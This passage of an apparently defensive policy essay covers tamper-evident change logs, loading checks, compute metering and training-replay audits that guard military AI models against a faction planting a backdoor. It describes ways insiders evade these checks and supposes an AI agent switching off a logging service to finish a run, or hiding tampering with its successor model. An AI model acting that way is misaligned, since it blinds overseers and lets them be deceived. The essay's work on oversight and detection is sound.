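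### Atlas, a log for machine learning

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a log of this kind for AI models, built by researchers at Intel Labs. A program running alongside the training software hashes every input and output file. The training code runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor designed to keep even the computer's owner from interfering. A key generated there signs each record. Every record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a checker can trace a finished model back to its data. The records go into a Merkle tree based on Rekor, an existing log for software signatures.

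Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on fine-tuning runs for two models, BERT and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Training took less than 8 per cent longer, mainly because writing the records took time. A ten-hour run would take less than 48 minutes longer, a small delay for a military that retrains a model every few weeks. But the researchers call their performance tests preliminary. They have yet to add support for training across many machines, and they report difficulties in extending the hardware protection to graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. The added time for a large command model could be quite different.

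Atlas is meant to catch dishonest cloud companies, file hosts and model suppliers, but it assumes that whoever runs the log is honest. A military cannot safely assume that if a faction can influence who is assigned to run the log.

### The split view

A dishonest operator who holds the key is better off showing different readers different versions of the log, called a split view, than rewriting it for everyone. The audit office already has the head with root 47, so he keeps showing it the original log. He shows the inspector general the version with the shortened entry and root 88. Each day he adds the same new entries to both versions and signs a head for each. Both readers receive valid signatures, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs, so the deception can continue for years if they never compare what they received.

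Laurie and colleagues concede that a misbehaving log can defeat their audits in this way, and that readers must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the remedy to other work. The simplest remedy is for readers to compare heads. A SHA-256 root is 64 characters in the usual notation, so two officials could read it to each other over the telephone. But an inspector may forget to call, and a faction may control her telephone line.

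A witness, an independent party that keeps and countersigns log heads, makes the comparison routine. When a new head arrives, the witness verifies the operator's signature and uses a consistency proof to check that the head extends the last one it accepted. It countersigns only if both checks succeed. In the format that *tlog cosignature* specifies, each witness adds one line to the head, beneath the operator's signature. A countersignature means only that this witness has seen no conflicting version, so an overseer needs several witnesses to be confident that none exists.

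*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposes that readers refuse any head that lacks enough countersignatures. An attacker who has stolen the operator's key must then either obtain many witnesses' keys or submit the forgery to an honest witness. Readers can check the signatures offline, so an attacker cannot prevent the check by blocking their connection. The paper's system, CoSi, collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds. A government would need perhaps four to ten witnesses and could simply attach each signature separately.

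### Who could serve

It should be hard for one faction to control several witnesses at once. Two offices are closer to one witness than two if the same minister can dismiss both of their heads.

An audit office is the obvious first choice of witness because it already checks records. The legislature could also run a witness. If the governing party controls the committee, the opposition's staff should have a separate one, since they have the strongest motive to report a conflict. A court registry could keep log heads as it keeps other filed documents, but judges might object to a more active role because they may have to try a case that depends on the log. Another armed service, such as the navy for an army's log, has secure networks and cleared staff, but it answers to the same defence minister and head of state.

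None of them needs to read the log's entries. Mih points out that a head reveals only the log's size and how often the operator issues heads. Even this may be too much to reveal for some secret programmes, so whether to publish the heads is a separate question.

### How many must sign

A single dishonest witness can defeat a simple majority rule. Suppose any three of five witnesses can approve a head, and a faction controls one of the five. The operator sends version A to two honest witnesses and version B to the other two. The faction's witness signs both, so each version has three signatures. The honest witnesses will discover the fraud if they later compare heads, but by then readers will have accepted both versions.

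Let n be the number of witnesses, q the number who must sign, and f the number whom a faction controls. Any two groups of q witnesses share at least 2q − n members. If this overlap is larger than f, it includes at least one honest witness, who will not sign conflicting heads. The log must also keep working if the faction's witnesses refuse to sign, so q can be at most n − f. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 3f + 1, the same rule that Syta and colleagues cite for systems whose members must agree even if some are dishonest.

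Requiring signatures from three of four witnesses tolerates one captured witness. The four would be an audit office, a legislature, a court and another service. Since a president may be able to influence both the other service and a compliant legislative majority, it is safer to require five signatures from seven witnesses, which tolerates two captured witnesses. The additional three could be the opposition's staff, a national archive and a second court.

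Haber and Stornetta proposed using a document's hash to select its signers at random from a large pool. If half of the pool were corrupt and 20 people had to sign, a forger would have to try about a million versions of the document before the hash selected only accomplices. This works well for a large public network, but a government has only a handful of suitable institutions, and a faction would deliberately choose which ones to target.

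### When a witness refuses or goes offline

A silent witness calls for a different response from one that refuses to sign, because the silence may be due to a power cut. The other witnesses can carry on if enough of them remain. CoSi lists the missing witnesses in the combined signature, so later readers can see who was absent. If the same witness is repeatedly absent, an overseer should find out whether someone is cutting its connection. The operator should also commit to a maximum interval between heads, as Mih's draft requires, so that the witnesses notice if the heads stop coming.

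A witness that refuses because a consistency check failed has found evidence of tampering. Mih's draft forbids treating this as a technical error and trying again. The witness should send the two heads and the failed proof to the other witnesses and the overseers. The recipients can repeat the calculation, so an honest witness does not have to rely on its reputation. A witness that refuses for political reasons and has no conflicting heads to show cannot credibly accuse the operator of fraud.

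It is harder to decide what the army may do when too few witnesses sign. If no training change can take effect without enough signatures, two of the four witnesses could block an urgent wartime repair by switching off their machines. If the army can carry on as normal, a faction has a reason to cut the witnesses' connections before it makes its change. A reasonable compromise would allow urgent changes but mark their entries as unwitnessed, alert every overseer at once, and require a full review when the witnesses return. Under Mih's rules, entries made after the last witnessed head have no more protection than those in an ordinary private log.

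### Choosing among four designs

Two other designs are worth comparing with a private log and a witnessed one. One stores the log on write-once drives. The other is a shared ledger, a database that several organisations each keep a full copy of and add entries to only by agreement, as in many cryptocurrencies. The costs below are rough judgements, because the published research contains no estimates of what any of these designs would cost a military.

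| Design | Cost | Whom an overseer must trust | On an isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once hardware | Low: special drives and a guarded room | The manufacturer and everyone with physical access | Works without a connection |
| Log held by one agency | Low: a server and a signing key | The agency | Works, but no outsider sees the heads |
| Witnessed log | Moderate: the same, plus a small computer and staff at each witness | Enough of the witnesses | Works; a courier can carry the heads out |
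| Shared ledger | High: a full server, storage and cleared staff at every member | More than two-thirds of the members | Stops if too few members can reach one another |

In the slides for their paper, Crosby and Wallach object that the security of write-once appliances depends on the hardware working correctly, whereas the operator of a cryptographic log has to prove that the log is intact. A thief could also replace a drive with one that has a cleaner history, but a witnessed log would expose the substitution.

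The shared ledger's one real advantage is that its members hold the entries themselves, so the record survives if one of them destroys its copy. Witnesses hold only the heads, so if the operator destroys the log, witnesses can prove that a log of a certain size existed but cannot restore any entries. However, a shared ledger would spread copies of classified records among institutions that may not be equipped to protect them. It also needs regular communication among its members, and much military AI training takes place on networks with no outside connection.

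A witnessed log on write-once drives, with encrypted backups in at least two places, is the better choice for most armed forces. The tree suits these drives because completed branches never change, so the software only has to write them once. On an isolated network, an officer can print each head, carry it to the witnesses and return with their signatures. If the officer makes this trip once a day, an insider has up to a day, plus the travel time, to rewrite the newest entries.

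## Catching changes that were never recorded

An append-only log protects only what people put into it, so its main weakness is omission. Suppose the army in the example has built its log well, with a Merkle tree, seven witnesses and write-once drives. The engineer can still train the model on rented computers, carry the new weights to the hangar and copy them onto the drones without recording any of it. Every proof will succeed, because nobody has altered an entry.

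To find an omitted change, an inspector has to compare the log with independent evidence, such as the weights in the machines and the hours the training chips were in use. Some chips can also sign reports of what they ran.

### The loading check

A loading check is a test that a platform, such as a drone or a command server, makes before it runs a model. The platform runs the model only if the model's hash and approvals appear together in the change record. Weights from a rented computer fail this test wherever the computer was, so the check is the best defence against replaced weights. Banerjee and Aarne call replacing the weights a model swap attack and consider signed hashes of the weights the most promising protection.

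The check needs no network link. Whoever delivers the weights also delivers a small release file containing the log entry, its inclusion proof and a log head with the witnesses' signatures. The platform already holds the public keys of the approving officers and the witnesses. It then does the following:

1. It hashes the weights, system prompt and filters and compares the results with the entry.
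2. It verifies both officers' signatures.
3. It uses the inclusion proof to confirm that the entry belongs to the log the witnesses signed.

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight. One processor core could hash that in about 70 seconds, so a ground crew has time to do this before take-off.

The record also contains old models, some with known flaws, and their approvals remain valid. To stop a faction from reloading one, each platform should keep a release counter that can only rise, and reject any model with a lower release number. An army that wants to return to an earlier model then has to make a new entry in the record.

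Release files could also expire. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes offline licences, which let an AI chip run for a set time or amount of computing before a regulator has to renew them. It would be safer for an expired release to raise an alarm and leave the aircraft flying. If expiry stopped them from flying, an enemy could ground the fleet by cutting the supply lines and waiting.

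### Who controls it, and why once is not enough

If the contractor that trains the model also maintains the loading program, the same engineer can replace both. A certification office that isn't involved in the training should sign the program, and the platform's start-up hardware should refuse to run any version that office hasn't signed. Changes to the list of trusted keys need their own entries in the record, because anyone who can add a key can use it to approve any change.

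The inspector general should not have the power to refuse a model, because an official who can ground the drones is part of the chain of command she is supposed to oversee. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) urges caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggests that several parties approve any enforcement. The inspector general needs a report of every refusal and override, and a copy of the loading program to test.

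A successful check shows that the model matched its record at that moment, but someone with access to a running server could later change the weights in its memory. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend comparing running models with their reference hashes periodically, ideally through a hardware-protected channel. The checks should come at random times, since an insider who knew the schedule could restore the approved weights shortly before each one. If checks average one a day, the chance that at least one falls during a six-hour swap is about 22 per cent. If they average one an hour, the chance is above 99 per cent. Engineers often compress weights before installing them, which changes the hash, so each compressed version also needs an entry in the record.

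A corrupted loading program could report the expected hash even if the weights had been changed. An inspector should therefore sometimes remove a drone's storage drive and hash the weights on her own computer. If a faction has altered 30 of 300 drones and she examines 20 at random, she has about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone. If the faction has altered only three, her chance falls to 19 per cent, so she should also examine every drone in the units best placed for a coup.

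She should also choose the machines by serial number and check that they work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recounts a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. They allegedly conspired in a smuggling scheme that used non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for servers already shipped to China.

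The faction can pass every loading check by training the weights elsewhere and logging them as the product of a recorded run. The hash and approvals match, and only the account of the training is false. Replaying the recorded run can expose this, and so can evidence of the hidden run.

### Comparing metered hours with logged runs

An accelerator-hour is one hour of work by one AI training chip, or accelerator. Compute accounting compares the metered accelerator-hours with the hours used by logged runs.

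The approach goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way for governments to detect very large training runs that break a law or treaty. Chips would save a hash of the weights in their memory at random moments, and their owner would have to produce a training history that explains each hash. Inspectors would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the argument an honest operator would make under such a scheme, which is that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

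That argument is much weaker for an army, because a harmful fine-tuning run can be tiny. Shavit says that the framework does not cover small training runs. Suppose the meters at a training centre show 10,000 accelerator-hours in a month and the log accounts for 9,700. The calculation below shows how much training could fit into the other 300. It uses Shavit's figure for the speed of an H100, a widely used Nvidia accelerator, and the roughly 50 per cent utilisation that Baker and colleagues describe as common in training.

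- Work per accelerator-hour: 10¹⁵ operations a second × 50% × 3,600 seconds = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.
- Work in 300 hours: 5.4 × 10²⁰ operations.
- Work per token (a word or part of a word), by a common rule of thumb: 6 × 70 billion parameters = 4.2 × 10¹¹ operations.
- Training text that fits in the gap: about 1.3 billion tokens.

Change 417 made two passes over 40,000 messages of perhaps 500 tokens each, or 40 million tokens in total. If the command model had 70 billion parameters, the run would take about 9.3 accelerator-hours. The 300-hour gap is large enough for 32 such runs. Sixteen accelerators would finish one in about 35 minutes.

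A monthly total is therefore far too coarse to reveal one such run, which accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of it. Innocent gaps in the records can be much larger. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) reports that an ordinary biology project used about 17,500 accelerator-hours for training, of which about 1,730, or nearly 10 per cent, went to crashed and failed runs. An army that logged only its successful runs could have a gap of that size without any wrongdoing.

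When the log also includes crashed runs, the army can compare the two records chip by chip and minute by minute. Sixteen chips that are all busy for the same 35 minutes with no logged job are easy to notice, even though they barely affect the total.

An engineer could also hide work inside a logged run by overstating how long it took. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating how many hours the declared work should need on efficiently used chips. For example, a run logged at 1,000 hours might have required only 1.44 × 10²¹ operations, which should take 800 hours at 50 per cent utilisation. The other 200 hours may reflect slow software or a second job. Because utilisation can vary from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, the gap does not prove that work was hidden, but an inspector could ask about it and re-run a short stretch of the job to measure its speed.

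### Whose meter, and what it can see

The people who train the model should not supply the meter readings. Baker and colleagues propose electricity meters on the units that power each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to reveal interference. If a contractor rents its chips, the cloud company's bills can serve as a meter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates billing records as usable now, but notes that they cover one provider at a time and omit chips on the customer's own premises. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits that compare each customer's jobs with its billed hours. They rate the method as new and moderately effective, and concede that firms could falsify the documents behind most such checks. The bills should therefore go straight from the cloud company to the overseer.

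Some servers, such as those that run the command model at a forward base, should never train anything. An inspector checking these servers mainly needs to know what kind of work each chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a probe that measures the current flowing into one chip. The detection software learned only what idling and permitted model use look like, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, some only about five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds.

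The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate a centre with 1,000 chips would get more than 100 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is a weak basis for an estimate. The reference recording of permitted work is a more serious problem. When Kimpson added the equivalent of 90 seconds of training to the part of the recording that sets the alarm threshold, the detector missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign of failure. An inspector should therefore control what the chip runs during the recording. Kimpson used a small model and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

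*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting the data that enters and leaves a cluster of chips, which would also give inspectors raw evidence of how the operator used the cluster. The paper doesn't cover undeclared hardware, and meters have the same limit. Anyone can rent sixteen chips for 35 minutes, and no instrument in the army's buildings would register it, so the loading check has to catch any model changed that way.

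### Hardware that signs what it ran

Some processors can produce a signed report about themselves, which is called remote attestation. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes this process for Intel processors and Nvidia accelerators. The processor measures the software it starts with and signs the measurements with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A remote checker verifies the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values. The accelerator's report shows that the accelerator is a genuine Nvidia chip running in its protected mode.

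An attestation report identifies the machine and its starting software but does not cover the training data. The attested software therefore has to hash the data and weights itself, as in Intel's prototype, Atlas. Spoczynski and colleagues, who designed Atlas, exclude physical attacks on the hardware from the threats they address. A military has to consider such attacks, because its contractor may have the machines for years. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, but argues that most such attacks cause damage that a later inspection would reveal. Inspectors therefore need to seal the machines and visit them, as well as check the signatures.

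Shavit's random snapshots would help most with omissions. A chip on an isolated network can keep hashes of the snapshots in memory that only its built-in software can write to. An inspector later reads the hashes and asks for the log entry behind each one, and a hash with no entry indicates a run that was never logged.

Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days, which is enough for training runs that last months. At that rate, a run of 9.3 accelerator-hours would have only about a 4 per cent chance of being captured in a snapshot. An army has far fewer chips to watch, so it could take a snapshot of each one every hour on average, which would raise the chance above 99.9 per cent. Training would pause briefly at each snapshot.

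*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further, proposing special processors that would attach a receipt to every intermediate result, stating how much computation and which data had gone into it. A checker could follow the receipts back to the random numbers from which training began, and so detect weights with a break in the chain. Armies cannot buy these processors yet. In April 2026 Ansari rated metering built into the chip as still needing research, and cited an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Current chips have performance counters, but their makers designed these for debugging, and operators can access them through the chip's own software. An army can introduce loading checks and electricity meters now, and add attestation as it replaces its chips.

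### Emergency patches

An enemy starts jamming radios in a new way at two in the morning, and an engineer at a forward base has a fix by four. A loading check that refused it could cost lives. The army therefore needs an override and a rule for late entry, for example:

- Two officers still approve the change, by voice if necessary. The platform stores their names, the time and the hash of the new weights.
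- The unit makes the log entry within 72 hours of loading, or within 24 hours of regaining contact if it was cut off. The entry shows both the loading time and the entry time.
- The data, code and test results follow within 14 days. If they do not, the platform returns to its last fully recorded model at the next maintenance, unless an officer outside the unit signs an extension.

The clearest sign of abuse is that one office has far more emergencies than others in similar conditions. If 2 per cent of all changes arrive late and one office is late with 6 of its 20, chance alone would produce that about twice in a million cases. A unit under fire may have good reasons for being late, so the inspector should compare it with other units under fire. She should also check the dates of the files, because a patch against Tuesday's jamming should not come from a training run that ended the week before.

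### Models that learn in the field

Some models keep adjusting their weights after deployment, perhaps to new terrain or radio signals. Banerjee and Aarne note that a model in training has no stable hash to check against. They also warn that outsiders could reward bad answers to steer a model that learns from its users. An enemy might try something similar with staged signals.

When a model learns in the field, the army can keep the main weights fixed and confine the learning to an adapter, a small separate file of additional weights. The loading check can then match the main file exactly. After each mission, the platform saves the adapter's hash and the new data, and enters them in the log when it returns. An army that cannot keep the data should discard the adapter. A model that decides whose orders are valid should not learn in the field, because the benefit is small and a faction could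 teach it to accept the faction's orders without starting a training run.

### Updates from a vendor

Many military models will start from a commercial base model whose training the army does not observe. When the vendor issues a new version, its weights match no earlier entry in the log, which would normally indicate an unrecorded change. The log therefore needs a separate type of entry for weights received from outside, with the vendor, the version, the hash on arrival, the vendor's signed description of what changed, and the army's own test results from before and after the update. It should also include a plain statement that the army has no record of the training.

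A vendor could let a customer check a model's signed history without revealing the data behind it. Spoczynski and colleagues designed Atlas to allow this, with the producer deciding who sees the data. Banerjee and Aarne add that a government with several suppliers could use the suppliers' models to check one another's work.

Models that stay on the vendor's servers are harder to check because the army cannot hash weights it does not hold, and the vendor could replace them overnight. The contract should fix the version and require the vendor to give notice of any change and to have its servers attest which weights they are running. If the vendor refuses, the army should not let that model pass on or authorise orders.

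### AI agents that could write the log

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, now write much of the code that people used to write. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of the coding agent Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. An agent that writes training code and starts training runs could easily fill in the log entries too.

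This could create omissions that nobody intended. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to finish a run by morning, but the logging service fills a disk and stops the job. If the agent has the right permissions, it might switch off the service and finish the run, leaving no record of it in the log.

An agent might also have a reason to hide a change. Banerjee and Aarne list AI agents with goals of their own among the four main threats to a model's integrity. They add that a model helping to build its successor would have ample opportunity to tamper with the training if no safeguards prevented it. If the same agent writes the entry, the inspector's only account of the tampering comes from the agent that did it, and that account will probably be clear and plausible.

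The logging service should therefore run on separate machines under separate administrators, where no agent has permission to stop it, configure it or delete its files. It should take its hashes directly from the storage system and from the scheduler that assigns jobs to chips. If the service is down, the scheduler should not start any training job, so that an agent cannot start unrecorded training by switching off the log.

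Agents may still draft the descriptive fields, such as the purpose of a change. The service should label that text as agent-written and store the hash of the agent's model, its instructions and the name of the person who started it. No agent should hold an approval key. Even if the rules allowed agents to hold keys, two agents built on the same model would not provide dual control, because whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other.

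## Testing entries and finding a harmful change

Suppose the entry for change 417 has passed every check so far. Nobody has altered it since March, and the weights in the drones match its final hash. An inspector still has to establish whether the 40,000 messages, code and settings listed in the entry turned the old weights into the new ones. She can do this by repeating the training, which takes computing time but little judgement.

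An inspector also has to ask whether the change was harmful. Repeating the training only checks whether the record is accurate, and an accurate record can describe a harmful change. She has to work out what the model learned from the data, and no known method guarantees that she will succeed.

### Repeating part of a run

To replay part of a run, the inspector loads a saved checkpoint, feeds in the recorded batches in their recorded order, and runs the recorded code up to the next checkpoint. She then compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones. If the engineer invented the checkpoint or trained on other data, the two sets of weights should differ.

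Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a formal scheme. They had civilian disputes in mind, such as who owns a stolen model, or whether a hired worker really did the training. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and logs the settings, the examples in each batch and signatures of those examples. The verifier then does the following:

1. She checks where the starting weights came from. If they are supposed to be random, she runs a statistical test on them. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs a proof of its own.
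2. She measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next.
3. She picks the largest movements in each pass through the data, because honest updates tend to be small and a forged record is likely to contain a jump.
4. She repeats those stretches and accepts each one if her weights land within a set distance of the recorded weights.

The change record already covers step 1, since the starting hash of each entry should match the final hash of an earlier one. Step 4 is the weak point. Two honest runs rarely give identical numbers, so the scheme needs a tolerance, and a dishonest trainer can try to stay within it. A year later, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included several of the same researchers, reported in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that the verification was not robust and that nobody could prove such a scheme robust without a better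 understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

One response is to require the trainer to fix the random seed and the order of the data in advance, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) do in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. This leaves the trainer fewer choices, which makes it much harder to construct a second, false history that ends in the same weights.

They also found a cheap test of whether the trainer used the data he listed. For an example d and a set of weights W, they define

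M(d, W) = average error on unseen examples − error on d.

Just after a model trains on an example, its error on that example drops, so M jumps, then fades as training continues. In experiments on GPT-2 and on Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, M was on average highest at the checkpoint immediately after the example's batch. A verifier can therefore take a few messages from each stretch of the record and check whether M peaks just after their recorded batches. Choi and colleagues report that their methods can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computing needed for the original run.

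The test is good at finding listed data that the trainer skipped, but much worse at finding unlisted data that the trainer added. Choi and colleagues also concede that any check that uses far less computing than the training run is almost certain to miss a record that is false about only a few examples. They rejected repeating the whole run because a government would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it audited. That objection is much weaker for an army that audits only its own fine-tuning runs.

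### Getting exactly the same numbers

An inspector needs a tolerance because rounding can keep an honest replay from giving exactly the recorded weights. Computers round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. An AI chip splits a long sum into thousands of parts, and different chips split it differently.

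What an army should store depends on whether an inspector can replay the training exactly. Hashes of individual steps are useful only if she can. If the replay is approximate, she can compare her result only with checkpoints that someone kept in full.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) show in *OPEN-1B* that exact replay can work across different types of hardware. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that adds numbers in the same order on every chip and computes each random number from the seed and a position. The order of the training data depends on the seed and the data files, not on how many machines share the work. They used this software to train a 1.6-billion-parameter model, and released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat any step of the pretraining on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and should get the same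 bits.

An inspector with such software would not have to borrow the contractor's machines. But the fixed order slows training somewhat, and a command model with 70 billion parameters would be more than 40 times as large as the one Gensyn trained. Donaghy and colleagues argue that exactness is worth the slowdown because a few data points can plant a backdoor, and the earlier probabilistic checks could miss them.

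### Drawing the steps after the seal

The civilian case closest to the army's is a client who gives data to an outside company and gets back a fine-tuned model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, designed an audit for it that works in this order:

1. The client and the company agree on the base model, the data and the settings before training starts.
2. During training, the company commits to a record of every step and saves the complete training state every few steps. The state includes the optimiser's running averages and the random number generator, because weights alone are not enough to continue a run exactly.
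3. When training ends, the company seals the whole record under one hash.
4. Only then does the auditor draw the steps to check, using random numbers that did not exist before the seal.
5. For each step drawn, she restores the last checkpoint before it, re-runs the training up to that step, and rejects the record if anything differs.

An army with a witnessed log already has a suitable seal, since the company cannot change the record after the witnesses countersign the log head. The random numbers can come from a public source that issues new ones at fixed times. On an isolated network, the inspector could roll dice in front of a second official.

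The chance of drawing an invalid step follows from counting. If a run has N steps, of which k are invalid, and the auditor draws s of them at random, then

chance of drawing at least one = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 10 draws from 200 steps, this gives 5.00 per cent if one step is invalid, 22.83 per cent if five are, and 40.85 per cent if ten are. To have a 90 per cent chance of drawing a single invalid step, the auditor would need 180 of the 200.

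In practice she does somewhat better, because she also repeats the steps between the checkpoint and the step she drew. For one set of five skipped updates, Xia and colleagues calculate that this raises the chance of covering at least one of them from about 23 to 55 per cent.

Xia and colleagues also tried directing the draws toward unusual steps. While it runs, the training program reports telemetry, such as how much the error changed at each step and how far the weights moved. The researchers ranked the steps by how unusual these figures were, took about 80 per cent of the draws from the top 15 per cent, and spread the rest over the whole run. They planted faults in 100-step runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters and calculated how many draws each method needed for a 90 per cent chance of picking a faulty step. The learning rate in the table controls the size of each adjustment to the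 weights.

| Planted fault | Faults in the top 15% | Draws: random / guided | Median audit time: random / guided | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 at five steps | 2 of 5 | 37 / 12 | 265 s / 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate × 4 at ten steps | 5 of 10 | 20 / 6 | 189 s / 63 s | −67% |
| Update skipped at five steps | 0 of 5 | 37 / 46 | 265 s / 365 s | +38% |

Using telemetry to guide the draws saved time when the faults left unusual figures and wasted time when they did not. An army should not count on the savings, because Xia and colleagues chose the number of draws knowing where the faults were, which a real auditor would not know, and timed every audit on the same honest run. The company also supplies the telemetry, so it could hide the unusual figures. When Xia and colleagues replaced the figures at the faulty steps of a 200-step run with smoothed values, guided sampling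 needed 92 draws, compared with 74 for random sampling. An inspector can use telemetry to choose extra steps, but she should make enough purely random draws to reach her target without it.

The complete audit worked in a trial on a model with 7 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues planted three faults in a 100-step training run: a false error figure, a false figure for how far the weights moved, and a skipped update. The auditing program sampled ten steps, accepted the first seven, and stopped at the eighth, where the record listed a weight movement of zero but replaying the step gave about 0.085. This took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught both.

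In further tests on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, replay reproduced all 2,100 steps bit for bit. The replay needed the same type of chip and the same software as the original run. The settings and record-keeping needed for exact replay slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13 to 50 per cent, depending on the length of the examples. That would be a long delay in a training run that lasts months, but fine-tuning often takes only hours.

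The auditor also has to see the data, batches and checkpoints for the steps she repeats. Zero-knowledge proofs could confirm the training without revealing this material, but they take far more computation to produce.

### Why the order of the data matters

Someone who plants data usually affects many steps, which makes the tampering easier to find than a single bad step, where the chance is 5 per cent. Suppose the engineer behind change 417 had listed 40,000 harmless messages and secretly replaced 250 of them during training. The run makes two passes through the data in batches of 64, so the replaced messages appear 500 times over 1,250 steps. If a random shuffle spreads them out, they affect about a third of the steps, and ten steps chosen at random have about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one affected step.

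If the engineer could choose the order of the data, he could fit the same 250 messages into about eight steps over the two passes. Ten draws would then include an affected step only about 6 per cent of the time. The seed that shuffles the data should therefore come from something he does not control. One option is to compute it from the hash of the data set and the first log head that the witnesses sign after he submits that hash.

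### What training statistics miss

Replay needs chips and stored checkpoints, so an overseer with a small budget might prefer to check only the statistics of a run. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *SciCheck*. A verifier trained her own reference model, then compared the statistics of each submitted run with those of the reference. The models had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter model is at least 14,000 times larger.

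Statistics alone were enough to detect some kinds of tampering, such as reversing the direction of many adjustments at every step. They failed on fabricated runs, in which the trainer stopped early and filled the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of the genuine statistics. With the three detectors Nguyen and colleagues tried, a fabricated run had at most a 56 per cent chance of looking more suspicious than an honest one, where guessing would give 50.

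Replaying randomly chosen segments did catch these runs. If the trainer fabricated a share f of a run's segments and the verifier replays k segments chosen at random, the record passes with a probability of at most (1 − f)^k. With ten segments replayed, at most 35 per cent of runs should pass when a tenth of the run is false, and at most 3 per cent when three-tenths is false. The measured pass rates were 31 to 49 per cent and 2 to 4 per cent. To catch at least 95 per cent of runs that are one-tenth false, the verifier needs to replay 29 segments.

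A single altered segment is much harder to find. Nguyen and colleagues, who give planting a backdoor as an example, put the chance of drawing that segment at only 1.5 to 12 per cent in their runs. Their tolerance for error also let one fabricated run pass even though the verifier had drawn a partly false segment. An exact comparison would have caught it, but the error was 0.58 and the limit for that model was 0.65.

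They also noticed a gap in their protocol that any army using such checks should close. It did not require the segments to join up, so a trainer could submit genuine segments from one run with the final model of another. An inspector has to check that each segment ends with the weights that start the next one, and that the final weights match those in the drones.

### A true record of a harmful change

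Replay compares a training run with its record. If the harmful data is in the record, a correctly run replay includes it and produces the same harmful model. In the actual change 417, the engineer listed all 1,200 planted messages as part of the data set. About 86 per cent of the training steps contain at least one planted message, and every step would reproduce exactly.

Xia and colleagues say their audit does not cover harmful data that the company has openly committed. They included such data in a large simulation as a negative control, a case the method is not supposed to catch. With ten draws from 200 steps, the simulated audit caught data missing from the record in about 4 to 41 per cent of trials, depending on how many steps were affected. It never caught the openly committed data, because that data does not meet their definition of a violation. The result therefore doesn't measure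 how hard the data would be to find by other means.

Even so, replay makes it harder to hide such data. An engineer who leaves the planted messages out of the record risks a mismatch an inspector can find without understanding the model. If he includes them, they stay in a store he cannot edit, where the inspector can search them for years.

The engineer may not need to plant many messages, since 250 documents were enough in the backdoor experiment described earlier. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models in which larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly. If the engineer had planted 250 messages among the 40,000 instead of 1,200, an officer who read 50 at random would have had a 27 per cent chance of seeing one, down from 78 per cent. The backdoor experiment doesn't show how many messages it would take to teach a behaviour as specific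 as obeying one staff office.

Testing the finished model cannot rule out a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A dishonest trainer can alter a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, so that testers who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find an input that the altered and clean versions classify differently. For certain simple types of model, the trainer can hide a backdoor even from an examiner who has the weights and the training data, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. This stronger result does not cover large language models, but it is another reason to prevent the engineer from controlling the seed that generates those numbers.

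### Searching the data

An inspector can begin by comparing the data with the stated purpose of the change. Change 417 was supposed to help the model read garbled messages, so every example should pair a garbled message with the correct reading or response. She can have software list the examples in which the correct answer is to accept an order with no confirmation from the chain of command. If she sorts these by sender, one staff office will have about 1,200 and the others almost none.

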